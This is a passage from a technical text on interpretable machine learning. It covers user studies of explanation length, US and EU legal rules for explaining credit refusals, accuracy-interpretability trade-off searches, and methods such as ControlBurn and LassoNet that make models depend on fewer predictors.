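Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that when people could see that a model used only two predictors, their estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people given an eight-predictor black box. They had expected people to follow the two-predictor model more closely, which would have been sensible for ordinary apartments because the model was more accurate than the participants.

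A third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured this differently. Participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model's prediction and could then revise it. The weight of advice is

|second estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

For example, someone who raises their estimate from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, weight of advice did not differ significantly between the groups.

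In the first experiment, participants who saw the two-predictor model's coefficients rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than those given the eight-predictor black box, but they did not follow the model more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

Longer explanations may be more convincing. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim collected about 3,000 judgements of how plausible rules seemed to people, and found no strong preference for short rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains. Lage and colleagues cite work by Bussone and colleagues on systems that advise clinicians, where overly detailed explanations increased trust but made clinicians rely on the system too much. Short or missing explanations prevented this overreliance but reduced trust.

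A lender that wanted applicants to accept its decisions might therefore prefer long explanations. This is a weak reason to use them, because an explanation can be convincing even when the model is wrong.

### Catching mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people notice a model's mistakes by using an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models add $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms account for $700,000 of the predicted $1.5 million price.

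People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price, although the researchers had expected them to be better at spotting the problem. Those who saw two coefficients estimated $1.48 million on average. In the second experiment, which used lower prices, the model predicted $150,000 and the group that saw two coefficients estimated $146,000 on average. The number of predictors had no strong effect on whether people corrected the mistake.

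In the third experiment, where participants first estimated every price without the model, seeing the coefficients did no harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. Coefficients may distract people from the apartment, and this distraction matters less if they have already studied it. Also, participants in the first two experiments could see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate, and those shown the coefficients may have guessed a higher price and then stayed close to it.

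The fourth experiment tested the first reason by leaving out the guessing step. It used only the two-predictor model and involved 800 people, some of whom saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the mistake less than those who had a black box. With the warning, the difference disappeared.

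This supports the idea that coefficients distract people, but it is odd that just two would overload anyone. If the amount of detail were the whole explanation, eight coefficients should have done clearly more harm than two. Visible coefficients may also make a prediction seem more credible. The experiments did not record what participants looked at or how they reasoned, so they cannot separate these explanations. A warning about unusual cases helped people catch mistakes, but reducing the number of predictors did not.

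### Making better decisions

The accuracy of people's final estimates hardly depended on how the model looked. The largest difference in average error between the four groups was about $16,000 in the first experiment, or 1% of the average price. In the second it was $4,000, or 3%. People who saw eight coefficients did slightly worse than the others in both experiments.

Having a model at all mattered more. On ordinary apartments, people with a model made smaller errors than people without one. But people with a model made larger errors than those without on a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which the model had overpriced. All of these results come from laypeople using linear models for one task, and an experienced estate agent might use eight coefficients better.

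More recent studies offer some support for brevity. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared six ways to explain an AI system's advice and scored each by how much information it contained. Two of them, including visual explanations, increased users' accuracy. The one with the most information, a set of questions for users to think about, did not, and the paper suggests that it overloaded them. This is only indirect evidence about length, because answering questions differs from reading an explanation in other ways too. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) studied systems that support breast cancer diagnosis, whose explanations ranged from none to very detailed. Concise, visually clear explanations focused on relevant information showed the most potential for reducing mental effort.

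But lower effort does not guarantee a better diagnosis. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a survey in which Rong and colleagues found that user studies often gave inconsistent results for trust, understanding and task performance. They attributed this mainly to differences in how researchers ran the studies.

### Four reasons for refusing a loan

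Lenders have to explain credit refusals even though researchers have not agreed on how long an explanation should be. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them of their right to receive those reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official commentary on the regulation.

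According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. The regulation sets no number, but the commentary says, without giving evidence, that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

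The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score.

Both methods work well on the refused applicant in the loan example, who has +1 on x1 and x4 and −1 on the rest, as long as the combination of x4 and x5 counts as one factor. This applicant scores 2 points below the average of all applicants on x2 and 1 point below it on both x3 and the combination. Compared with the average of the six possible applicants who just pass, with a score of 1, the applicant is 4/3 of a point lower on each of the three factors. Neither method lists x1, which counts in the applicant's favor, whereas a ranking by absolute Shapley value does.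 Both give reasons that contain the same four predictors as the minimum sufficient reason.

The methods are less suited to a model with interactions if each predictor has to be a separate reason. A letter that listed only x4 would tell this applicant very little, because the effect of x4 depends on x5. Four principal reasons also may not be enough to guarantee the refusal. Four are always enough in the loan model, where no minimum sufficient reason has more than four predictors, but a minimum sufficient reason in the thousand-predictor model of Subercaseaux and colleagues had 251 predictors.

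A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender has used a credit score. The lender must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or up to five if one of them is the number of inquiries about the applicant's credit report. It must still give its reasons for the refusal in addition to these factors. If it refuses an application because of unpaid debts in the applicant's credit history, it must say so, not just disclose that it used a credit report. This limits how far a bank can shorten its explanation by naming a ready-made "credit rating" as the only predictor.

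Recent changes to the regulation left the rules on reasons in place, but the CFPB has withdrawn some of the guidance. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* includes two documents withdrawn on May 12, 2025, one on credit decisions by complex algorithms and one on the use of sample forms. In an example from the second, quoted by the National Law Review, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be a specific enough reason if an algorithm refused an applicant because of their profession. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

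The CFPB also amended Regulation B itself, effective July 21, 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) describes three main changes, which concern liability for practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate, statements that discourage people from applying, and special-purpose credit programs. None changes the duty to give reasons, and the commentary still includes the advice that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

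### What counts as an intelligible explanation in the EU

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. It does not specify how many factors to include. In February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month, the EU's highest court explained what the phrase requires.

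An Austrian phone company refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, press release on the judgment, 2025). Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case to the Court of Justice, the information she received even indicated that her credit standing was very good.

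The Court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted her to receive the mathematical formula and her value for each factor, among other details. But the Court held that neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, so an explanation with perfect fidelity can still fail to meet the legal requirement.

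The ruling requires more than the US commentary in one respect, because an applicant who is told only "length of residence" does not learn how the lender used that information. A company also cannot refuse to explain just because its method is a trade secret. It must give the protected information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their personal data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation can be very short. In the loan example, changing any one of x2, x3, x4 or x5 would turn the refusal into an approval, so the bank could name one predictor instead of the four in the minimum sufficient reason.

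Shorter explanations of this kind are not necessarily clearer. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people assessed loan applications with help from an AI system. They said they understood explanations based on the predictors' contributions better than explanations of what would have changed the result. But these participants were making the decisions, and a refused applicant who wants to know what to do next may find an explanation of what would have changed the result more useful.

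The bank can also choose which change to mention. If x3 is the applicant's sex, the bank can truthfully say that a different value of x2 would have led to approval, without revealing that a different sex would have too.

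## Choosing models for accuracy and interpretability together

Few people can say in advance how much accuracy they would give up to drop a predictor, and a multi-objective search doesn't require them to. The analyst trains many models, scores each on error and one or more measures of interpretability, and looks at the results before choosing.

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The search discards dominated models. Those that remain form the Pareto front, where improving one measure always makes another worse.

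Suppose again that the example formula, f = 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4·x5, describes which applicants repay. Approving everyone uses no predictors and is wrong for half of the applicants. Approving those with x1 = +1 uses one predictor and is wrong for 12.5%, and the full formula uses five and is never wrong. These three rules form the Pareto front. The majority vote of x1, x2 and x3 is also wrong for 12.5% but uses three predictors, so the rule based on x1 dominates it. If the bank instead measures the squared error of an estimated score, the front has five models, with errors of 15, 6, 2, 1 and 0 for zero, one, two, three and five predictors. Whether a two-predictor model is worth considering therefore depends on the error measure.

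### The wine-quality search

Molnar and colleagues ran such a search on data about 4,870 white wines. The models used eleven properties, such as alcohol and residual sugar, to predict a quality score from 0 to 10. The search covered six types of model, including single decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, and varied settings such as tree depth. Its four objectives were mean absolute error, number of predictors, interaction strength and main effect complexity. After 500 iterations, it kept 27 models, with errors from 0.41 to 0.63. The table shows the most accurate of these models under different restrictions.

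| Restriction | Model | Error | Predictors | Interaction strength | Main effect complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Boosted trees, depth 8 | 0.41 | 11 | 0.64 | 4.2 |
| Interaction strength of at most 0.2 | Boosted trees, depth 3 | 0.52 | 11 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Main effect complexity of 1 | Support vector machine | 0.58 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| At most seven predictors | Decision tree | 0.59 | 4 | 0.20 | 2 |

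Comparing these models shows users how much accuracy they lose with each restriction. The four-predictor tree's error is 0.18 points (44%) higher than the best boosted model's, a small difference on a ten-point scale. A user who saw only one of the two models would not know how close they are. The tree is also almost as accurate as the support vector machine, which uses all eleven predictors but models each one's effect as a straight line, with no interactions.

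The errors come from the same cross-validation that guided the search, so the lowest is probably a little too low. A search through hundreds of models favors those that happened to do well on these particular splits of the data.

### Shares of predictors, pairs and reversals

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, let the search itself decide which predictors a model may use and combine. They define three measures, all of which are better when lower:

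- Feature sparsity uses the share of predictors that can change the output.
- Interaction sparsity uses the share of pairs that interact. Two predictors do not interact if the model equals the sum of two functions, each of which ignores one of them.
- Sparsity of non-monotone effects uses the share of predictors for which an increase raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others.

The example model scores 5/5, 1/10 and 2/5 because it uses all five predictors, one of the ten possible pairs interacts, and the effects of x4 and x5 are non-monotone. The direction of each of these two effects depends on the value of the other predictor, and main effect complexity does not capture this reversal. The majority vote is better on all three measures, with scores of 3/5, 0/10 and 0/5.

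Like the alpha score, these shares improve when the data contain unused columns. Adding five such columns would change the example model's scores to 5/10, 1/45 and 2/10. The second measure also does not account for the strength of an interaction.

Schneider and colleagues also count indirect links, to penalise interactions among three or more predictors. If x3 interacts with x4, and x4 with x5, they count x3 and x5 as a pair too. Adding the term x3·x4 to the example model would therefore raise its second score from 1/10 to 3/10.

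### Searching over groups of predictors

Counting indirect links divides the predictors into separate groups. Each candidate in the search puts every predictor either in a group of unused predictors or in a group whose members may interact only with each other. Members of a group share one setting for whether their effects must be monotone, because an interaction with an unconstrained predictor could reverse an effect that is supposed to be monotone. The right grouping for the example model is {x1}, {x2} and {x3}, all monotone, and {x4, x5}, unconstrained.

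The search is an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 100 candidates, each combining a grouping with training settings for XGBoost, a gradient boosting program. In each round, it creates ten new candidates by combining existing ones and making random changes. It then trains the new models, scores them, and keeps the 100 candidates that are closest to the Pareto front and well spread along it.

To combine two groupings, the algorithm copies a group from one into the other and removes its members from their old groups. For example, copying {x4, x5} into {x1}, {x2, x4}, {x3, x5} gives {x1}, {x2}, {x3}, {x4, x5}. After training, the algorithm checks which predictors and interactions the model used and updates the grouping.

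The starting candidates are more likely to include predictors that carry information about the outcome on their own. This makes the search faster on most tasks. But x4 and x5 carry no information about the loan decision on their own, so the search would be unlikely to start with them and might have to find them through random changes.

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, addresses this problem by scoring pairs of predictors on the information they give about the outcome together, minus the information each gives alone. The score is about 0.05 bits for x4 and x5, so the pair passes a screen that each would fail alone. But x1 and x2 score 0.09 bits even though no term in the formula combines them, so a positive score does not prove that the model needs an interaction.

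### Results against XGBoost and Explainable Boosting Machines

Schneider and colleagues tested the search on 20 yes-or-no prediction tasks with 4 to 970 predictors. They compared it with standard XGBoost, an untuned random forest, an elastic net (a linear model that combines the lasso and ridge penalties) and an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). An EBM uses boosting to fit one curve per predictor and adds a limited number of pairwise interactions. They gave each method eight hours on one processor and repeated every run ten times.

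On average, the search found a model that dominated the EBM in 46% of runs, XGBoost in 40%, the elastic net in 30% and the random forest in 81%. The competing models together never dominated the whole front that the search found.

The 40% for XGBoost also shows the limits of the method. Standard XGBoost usually uses nearly all predictors and pairs, so almost any model from the search that matched its accuracy would dominate it. So in most of the remaining runs, XGBoost was probably more accurate than every model the search found.

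The scoring also favors the search. Schneider and colleagues count an effect as monotone only if the training procedure guarantees it, because users who need monotone effects usually need a guarantee. Every predictor in an EBM or a standard XGBoost model therefore counts as non-monotone, even if its curve rises steadily.

One task was to predict days with high ozone levels from 72 predictors. The table shows three of the 16 models the search returned, along with the competitors.

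| Model | AUC | Predictors | Interacting pairs | Non-monotone predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, fewest predictors | 0.802 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Search, intermediate | 0.878 | 5 | 0% | 1 |
| Search, most accurate | 0.906 | 31 | 14.8% | 31 |
| Elastic net | 0.894 | 57 | 0% | 0 |
| EBM | 0.902 | 72 | 0.8% | 72 |
| XGBoost | 0.915 | 72 | 100% | 72 |
| Random forest | 0.839 | 72 | 100% | 72 |

A model with five predictors and no interactions predicts better than the random forest and comes within 0.037 of XGBoost. The search found no model that dominates the EBM here, because the only one more accurate than the EBM has many more interactions.

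Which models belong on the front is also uncertain. The search chose the 16 models by cross-validation, but the AUC values come from data it had not used, and on that data at least three of the models are no longer on the front. One of these, with 16 predictors and an AUC of 0.873, is worse than the five-predictor model on every measure.

A model that uses a smaller share of the predictors may still use too many to explain. On a task with 308 predictors, the most accurate models from the search had an average AUC of 0.860, against 0.864 for XGBoost, and used 29% of the predictors, or about 89. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a model with low scores can be complex and say domain experts must check whether the groups make sense.

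They also ran an ordinary multi-objective search, which could change XGBoost's settings but not choose groups. It did better than the group search only on tasks with few predictors, where choosing groups gains little. Limiting each tree to two levels of questions lowered the share of runs in which the group search dominated XGBoost from 40% to 31%. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) explains that tree depth limits how many predictors can interact, but that trees can safely be deeper if the analyst restricts which predictors may interact.

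Later studies examine other objectives and constraints. *MOSS* (Liu, 2025) adds stability under small changes in the data. Its method finds the Pareto front between accuracy and stability for small sets of rules, and it outperformed leading rule-based methods on both. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) tests monotonicity constraints on boosted trees that predict credit default. The constraints reduced accuracy only modestly, and on large datasets well-chosen ones could leave it almost unchanged. Such constraints make each predictor's effect easier to describe, but they don't reduce the number of predictors.

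### The price of interpretability

Two models with the same number of predictors may not be equally easy to explain. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, score a model by the path of simple steps that leads to it. In a linear model, each step changes one coefficient. In a decision tree, each step splits one leaf. Starting from an empty model, the steps produce models m1, m2 and so on up to mK, the model to be explained. The interpretability loss of the path is

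L = γ·c(m1) + γ²·c(m2) + … + γᴷ·c(mK),

where c is a model's error and γ is a positive number that the user chooses. The loss of a model is the lowest loss of any path that leads to it, and a lower loss means a more interpretable model. If γ is very large, the model with the fewest steps wins, so the method amounts to counting coefficients or splits. If γ is small, the early steps matter most.

The paper's worked example predicts a child's age from height and weight, which have a correlation of 0.9. On standardised data, the best linear model is 2.12·height − 0.94·weight, with a mean squared error of 0.25, compared with 2.04 for the empty model. The table compares three paths to the best model. All the losses, and the errors for the first two steps of the last path, are calculated from the paper's figures.

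| Steps | Error after each step | Loss with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Height to 2.12, weight to −0.94 | 1.13, 0.25 | 1.38 |
| Weight to −0.94, height to 2.12 | 4.74, 0.25 | 4.99 |
| Height to 1.70, weight to −0.94, height to 2.12 | 0.60, 0.43, 0.25 | 1.28 |

Starting with weight gives more than twice the error of the empty model, because the coefficient is negative even though heavier children tend to be older. The coefficient makes sense only once height is taken into account. At γ = 1, the three-step path has a lower loss than either two-step path, because its first step is more accurate. At γ = 10, the penalty on the extra step outweighs this advantage.

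A greedy approach, which picks the most accurate model available at each step, gives an error of 0.42 after one step and 0.39 after two. Its first step is better than any in the table, but its second does not reach the best model. The price of interpretability is the trade-off between a model's loss and its error, which Bertsimas and colleagues plot as a Pareto front. They note that minimising a weighted sum of loss and error can miss some models on the front.

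They also applied the method to test scores in Californian schools. An existing model used only the percentage of pupils who qualified for a reduced-price lunch and had an error of 0.122. Four steps reduced this to 0.097, close to the minimum of 0.095 with all ten predictors. The first step added average income in the district and hardly changed the error. The second adjusted the coefficient for school lunches, and the last two added the percentage of English learners and spending per pupil. A greedy search would not have chosen the first step, even though that step prepared for the later improvements.

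This method measures how well an explanation works when presented one piece at a time, which a count of predictors ignores. But the loss includes the final model's error, so inaccuracy also lowers a model's measured interpretability. Bertsimas and colleagues also rely on the intuition that people read models term by term, not on experiments with readers.

### Whether interpretable models have to be less accurate

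Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She argues that when the predictors are meaningful and the data is well prepared, complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones. Understanding a model can also improve its accuracy by revealing errors in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly, and the most accurate models were sparse.

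Rudin also discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced three rules based only on age, sex and number of previous offences, with similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, the method adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Using fewer predictors also reduces the chance of a data entry error. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

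COMPAS is weak evidence that simple models can match complex machine learning, because experts designed it by hand. Rudin herself says it would be interpretable if its owner published it. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is more relevant. Entrants had to build a black-box model that predicted credit default and then explain it, but Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well.

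Rudin's general argument uses the Rashomon set, the set of models whose accuracy is close to the best possible on the data. If this set contains many different models, at least one of them is probably simple. Noise in the outcomes makes this more likely. In the loan example, using only x1 is 12.5 percentage points less accurate than using the full formula. If a random 20% of applicants do the opposite of what the formula predicts, the error rate is 27.5% with x1 alone and 20% with the full formula, a gap of 7.5 points. At 40%, the gap is only 2.5 points, which a bank with few records might not detect. But Rudin offers the argument as a theory, and even if a simple model exists, it may be hard to find.

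The measured accuracy gap between simple and complex models varies widely. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand in which simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. It recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity. Selbæk and Hammer's additive model came within 0.017 AUC of the black boxes on average, but on the superconductor data, linear regression had twice the squared error of a random forest.

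Krishnamoorthy's method came within 0.014 AUC of tuned boosted trees on average, with 14 to 28 times fewer components. It did worse when the outcome depended on interactions among more than two predictors. The average covers 24 real datasets and 16 artificial ones designed to test interactions, so the gap on ordinary data may be different. EBMs were slightly more accurate than Krishnamoorthy's method but needed much larger tables of values to describe their curves.

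Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with each other on 216 datasets, so their results do not measure the gap between these methods and black boxes. On the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, EBMs ranked highest, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear models ranked near the bottom. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had only a slight lead, and most other methods performed about equally well.

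Simple models therefore seem to lose less accuracy in yes-or-no predictions, which is consistent with Rudin's examples from courts and credit. One reason may be that, as in the loan model, adding x2 and x3 to x1 improves the estimated score but not the decisions. That cannot be the whole reason, because Billa and colleagues found the same overlap between methods when they scored predicted probabilities.

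Restricting the number of predictors did not always reduce accuracy. The lasso kept fewer coefficients than ordinary linear regression but was not significantly less accurate. On larger datasets, symbolic regression still produced short formulas, but its accuracy fell relative to that of other methods. Billa and colleagues suspect that its penalty on length was too strict for it to use the finer patterns that more data can reveal.

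*XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that was more accurate than other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and matched XGBoost on two. But XGBoost is no longer the most demanding standard. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) describe pretrained models such as TabPFN and TabICL as the state of the art for tabular data. Their interpretable version performs as well as these models on 55 datasets and makes each prediction a weighted average of the outcomes of training cases. They measure how many cases effectively contribute with the same formula as the effective number of predictors. A user can therefore see which earlier applicants influenced a decision, but not which few predictors did.

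Much of the evidence against a trade-off concerns models that are interpretable in some way other than using few predictors. On the ozone data, for example, an EBM that used every predictor was nearly as accurate as XGBoost, while the five-predictor model was less accurate than both. Rudin's short rule lists show that a few predictors are sometimes enough, but the ozone and wine results show that limiting a model to a few predictors can also make it much less accurate.

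Rudin proposes that the law should forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Under that rule, a bank using the full loan formula would have to disclose that x1 alone gets 87.5% of decisions right. Customers and regulators could then judge whether the other four predictors were worth including.

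## Making black-box models depend on fewer predictors

A gradient boosting model with 500 trees, each six questions deep, has 32,000 leaves. Each leaf is an if-then rule, so a complete description of the model takes 32,000 sentences. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) trained such a model to predict household income from a US survey with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 predictors. It explained 55% of the variance on new cases. A single tree with four leaves was much easier to describe but explained only 28%. They then cut the large model down to ten rules, which explained 50%.

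### Extracting rules from tree ensembles

Every node of a tree marks the end of a possible rule. A path that runs from the top of the tree to a leaf gives a long rule, and a path that stops earlier gives a shorter one. The rule predicts the average outcome of the training cases that reach its last node. The optimiser decides which rules to keep and how much weight to give each of them by minimising

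½ Σ (y − Σ w·r)² + (1/2γ) Σ w², subject to Σ a·z ≤ K.

In this formula, y is a case's outcome minus the overall average, and r is a rule's prediction for that case, which is zero if the rule does not apply. For each rule, z is 1 if the optimiser keeps it and 0 if not, w is its weight, and a is the amount it counts towards the total limit K. The term with γ is a ridge penalty, which mainly makes the problem easier to solve. The optimiser cannot keep both a rule that ends at one node and a rule that ends further down the same branch.

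The value a assigned to each rule determines what K limits. If a is 1 for every rule, K is the maximum number of rules. a can also be the number of conditions in the rule, which favors short rules, or the number of different predictors in it. On a dataset about wind speeds, all three choices gave similar accuracy, but the last one led to models with fewer predictors overall.

For the example model, f = 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4·x5, the preferred set of rules depends on how complexity is measured. Two rules, "if x1 and x2 are both +1, predict 5" and "if both are −1, predict −5", explain 83% of the variance of the score, with a prediction of zero in all other cases. Counting the predictors in each rule gives this pair a total of 4. Four one-condition rules, two for x1 and two for x2, have the same total and explain 87%. A limit on the number of rules therefore favors the first set, while a limit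 on the predictor count favors the second, although both sets use the same two predictors. None of the three complexity measures limits the number of different predictors in the whole explanation, because they count each rule's predictors separately.

Finding the best set is difficult because the number of possible sets is enormous. A formula gives the best weights for any given set, so the algorithm only has to search over the sets. The error is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the choices, so a plane touching it at one point never rises above it elsewhere. The algorithm computes such a plane for its current set, then uses a solver to find the set with the lowest error that all the planes so far allow. It repeats these steps from the new set until the planes rule out a lower error for any other set. With 100 trees of depth three and 1,000 cases, the algorithm found the best 20 rules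 in under two seconds, while two commercial solvers failed to do so in three hours. With 500 trees of depth four and 10,000 cases, it needed almost an hour.

For larger ensembles, Liu and colleagues use an approximate version that replaces the budget with a penalty for each rule and improves one tree at a time while leaving the others unchanged. Varying the penalty can produce a series of models of different sizes within about five minutes.

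They tested the approximate version on 25 datasets with numerical outcomes. When they cut a boosted ensemble to ten rules, the share of variance it explained fell by about 10% (median). The best earlier method, FIRE, cannot shorten the rules it selects. The new method explained about 8% more variance than FIRE when the original trees had depth three, and about 50% more when they had depth seven.

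The paper's most detailed example is predicting how long patients stay in intensive care, using 217 predictors and data from 21,023 admissions. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees explained 32% of the variance. Ten rules extracted from it explained 31%, compared with 21% for a single tree and 19% for a lasso. The rules contain 19 conditions and use 12 of the 217 predictors. A doctor can use them as a scorecard by checking which rules apply to the patient and adding up the days they contribute.

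The effect of a single predictor is still hard to read from this scorecard. Mechanical ventilation appears in four rules, always with other conditions, and adds anything from zero to almost ten days to the prediction depending on those conditions. The study measured accuracy and computing time but did not test whether doctors understood the scorecard. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, readers coped with ten lines of rules and took a few seconds longer, but they did not have to add up contributions from overlapping rules.

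### Selecting trees that use few predictors

An analyst whose main concern is the number of predictors can select whole trees instead of rules. Liu, Xie and Udell (2021), in *ControlBurn*, start from a forest and give each tree i a weight wi of at least zero. They then minimise

prediction error + λ Σ ui·wi,

where ui is the number of predictors that tree i uses. As in the lasso, a large enough λ makes many weights exactly zero. Those trees drop out, and so does any predictor that no remaining tree uses. The last step trains a new forest on the remaining predictors, because the penalty also shrinks the weights of the trees it keeps.

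The method works only if the trees use different predictors. If every tree is so deep that it uses every predictor, the penalty can only keep all of them or none. ControlBurn therefore starts with trees that contain a single question and adds deeper ones only when the shallow ones stop improving the predictions.

ControlBurn's main advantage is with correlated predictors, which can each look unimportant because a forest divides the importance among them. To demonstrate this, the researchers added invented heights, weights and bone lengths to data on Titanic passengers. Age and sex then fell below some of the invented predictors in the forest's importance ranking. ControlBurn selected sex, passenger class, and either age or an invented predictor correlated with it.

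Limited to three predictors on the Adult income data, ControlBurn chose years of education, capital gains and being married. Ranking predictors by random forest importance instead selected age, capital gains and a census weight unrelated to income. Across 43 datasets, however, the two methods usually gave AUC values within 0.01 of each other when selecting up to ten predictors. ControlBurn did clearly better mainly where predictors were correlated. The comparison does not measure how much accuracy is lost by dropping the other predictors.

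Liu, Xie and Udell set the limit at ten because larger ensembles "can be difficult to interpret", but they did not test this with readers. They acknowledge that their method trades stability for sparsity. When two predictors are highly correlated, an arbitrarily small change in the data can make the method switch from one to the other. Two banks with almost identical records could therefore give applicants different reasons for the same decision. A follow-up, *ControlBurn* (2022), can choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which finds the most accurate model but not necessarily one that people can read.

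A simpler approach penalizes each new predictor while a tree is growing. Normally, training chooses the split that most reduces the error. With the penalty, a split on a predictor that the tree has not yet used must reduce the error by at least an extra amount c. Among several correlated predictors, the tree then keeps using the one it chose first. A collection of such trees may still use many predictors, because each tree can start with a different one. In boosting, the penalty would have to exempt any predictor that an earlier tree in the sequence has used.

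Suppose a boosting program fits the example score with a penalty of 0.4 for each new predictor. Using x1 reduces the squared error by 9, x2 by 4 and x3 by 1, so each reduces it by more than the penalty. Using x4 and x5 together would also reduce the error by 1, which is more than their combined penalty of 0.8. But the program adds one split at a time, and a split on x4 alone doesn't reduce the error, so the program never goes on to split on x5 and misses the interaction.

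### Selecting predictors inside a neural network

The lasso cannot remove a predictor from a neural network by setting one coefficient to zero, because each predictor has a separate weight for every unit in the first layer. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, solve this by adding a linear part to the network, with one coefficient θj for each predictor. Training minimises

prediction error + λ Σ |θj|, subject to |Wjk| ≤ M·|θj|,

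where Wjk is the weight between predictor j and unit k of the first layer. When the penalty reduces θj to zero, all the weights of that predictor must be zero too, and the network no longer uses it. If M is zero, only the linear part remains and the method is the ordinary lasso. If M is very large, the constraint hardly matters. The default is 10.

Unlike the ordinary lasso, LassoNet can keep x4 and x5 in the example model. When x4 and x5 are each +1 or −1, x4·x5 equals |x4 + x5| − 1, which two units can compute with first-layer weights of 1. If M is 10, the linear coefficients of x4 and x5 need to be only 0.1, and the rest of the network can cancel their linear effect. Including the interaction therefore adds only a small penalty.

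Training starts with a network that uses every predictor and then raises λ in small steps, so that predictors drop out gradually. Each step begins from the previous network, so training the whole series of models takes about as much computation as training a single one. Starting with few predictors and adding more gave worse predictions on new cases.

Lemhadri and colleagues compared networks trained on all the predictors with new networks trained on the 50 that LassoNet selected:

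| Data | Number of predictors | Accuracy with all | Accuracy with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in mice | 77 | 99.0% | 95.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 92.8% | 87.3% |
| Clothing images | 784 | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Spoken letters | 617 | 95.3% | 88.5% |
| Photographs of 20 objects | 400 | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Activity recorded by smartphone | 561 | 85.3% | 84.9% |

Cutting the number of predictors by 91% lowered accuracy on the smartphone data by only 0.4 percentage points, while accuracy on the spoken letters fell by 6.8 points. LassoNet was at least as accurate as three other selection methods on every dataset. But 50 predictors are too many for a person to take in as an explanation, and the network can still combine them in complicated ways. The evaluation measured accuracy and did not involve readers.

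### Training a network to resemble a small tree

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, penalise a network if a person would need a large decision tree to imitate it. Their procedure fits a tree to the network's yes-or-no predictions and calculates the average path length, which is the average number of questions needed to reach a prediction. Training then minimises the prediction error plus λ times this length. They chose path length over the number of nodes because a tree may need long paths for a few unusual cases and still be quick to use for most.

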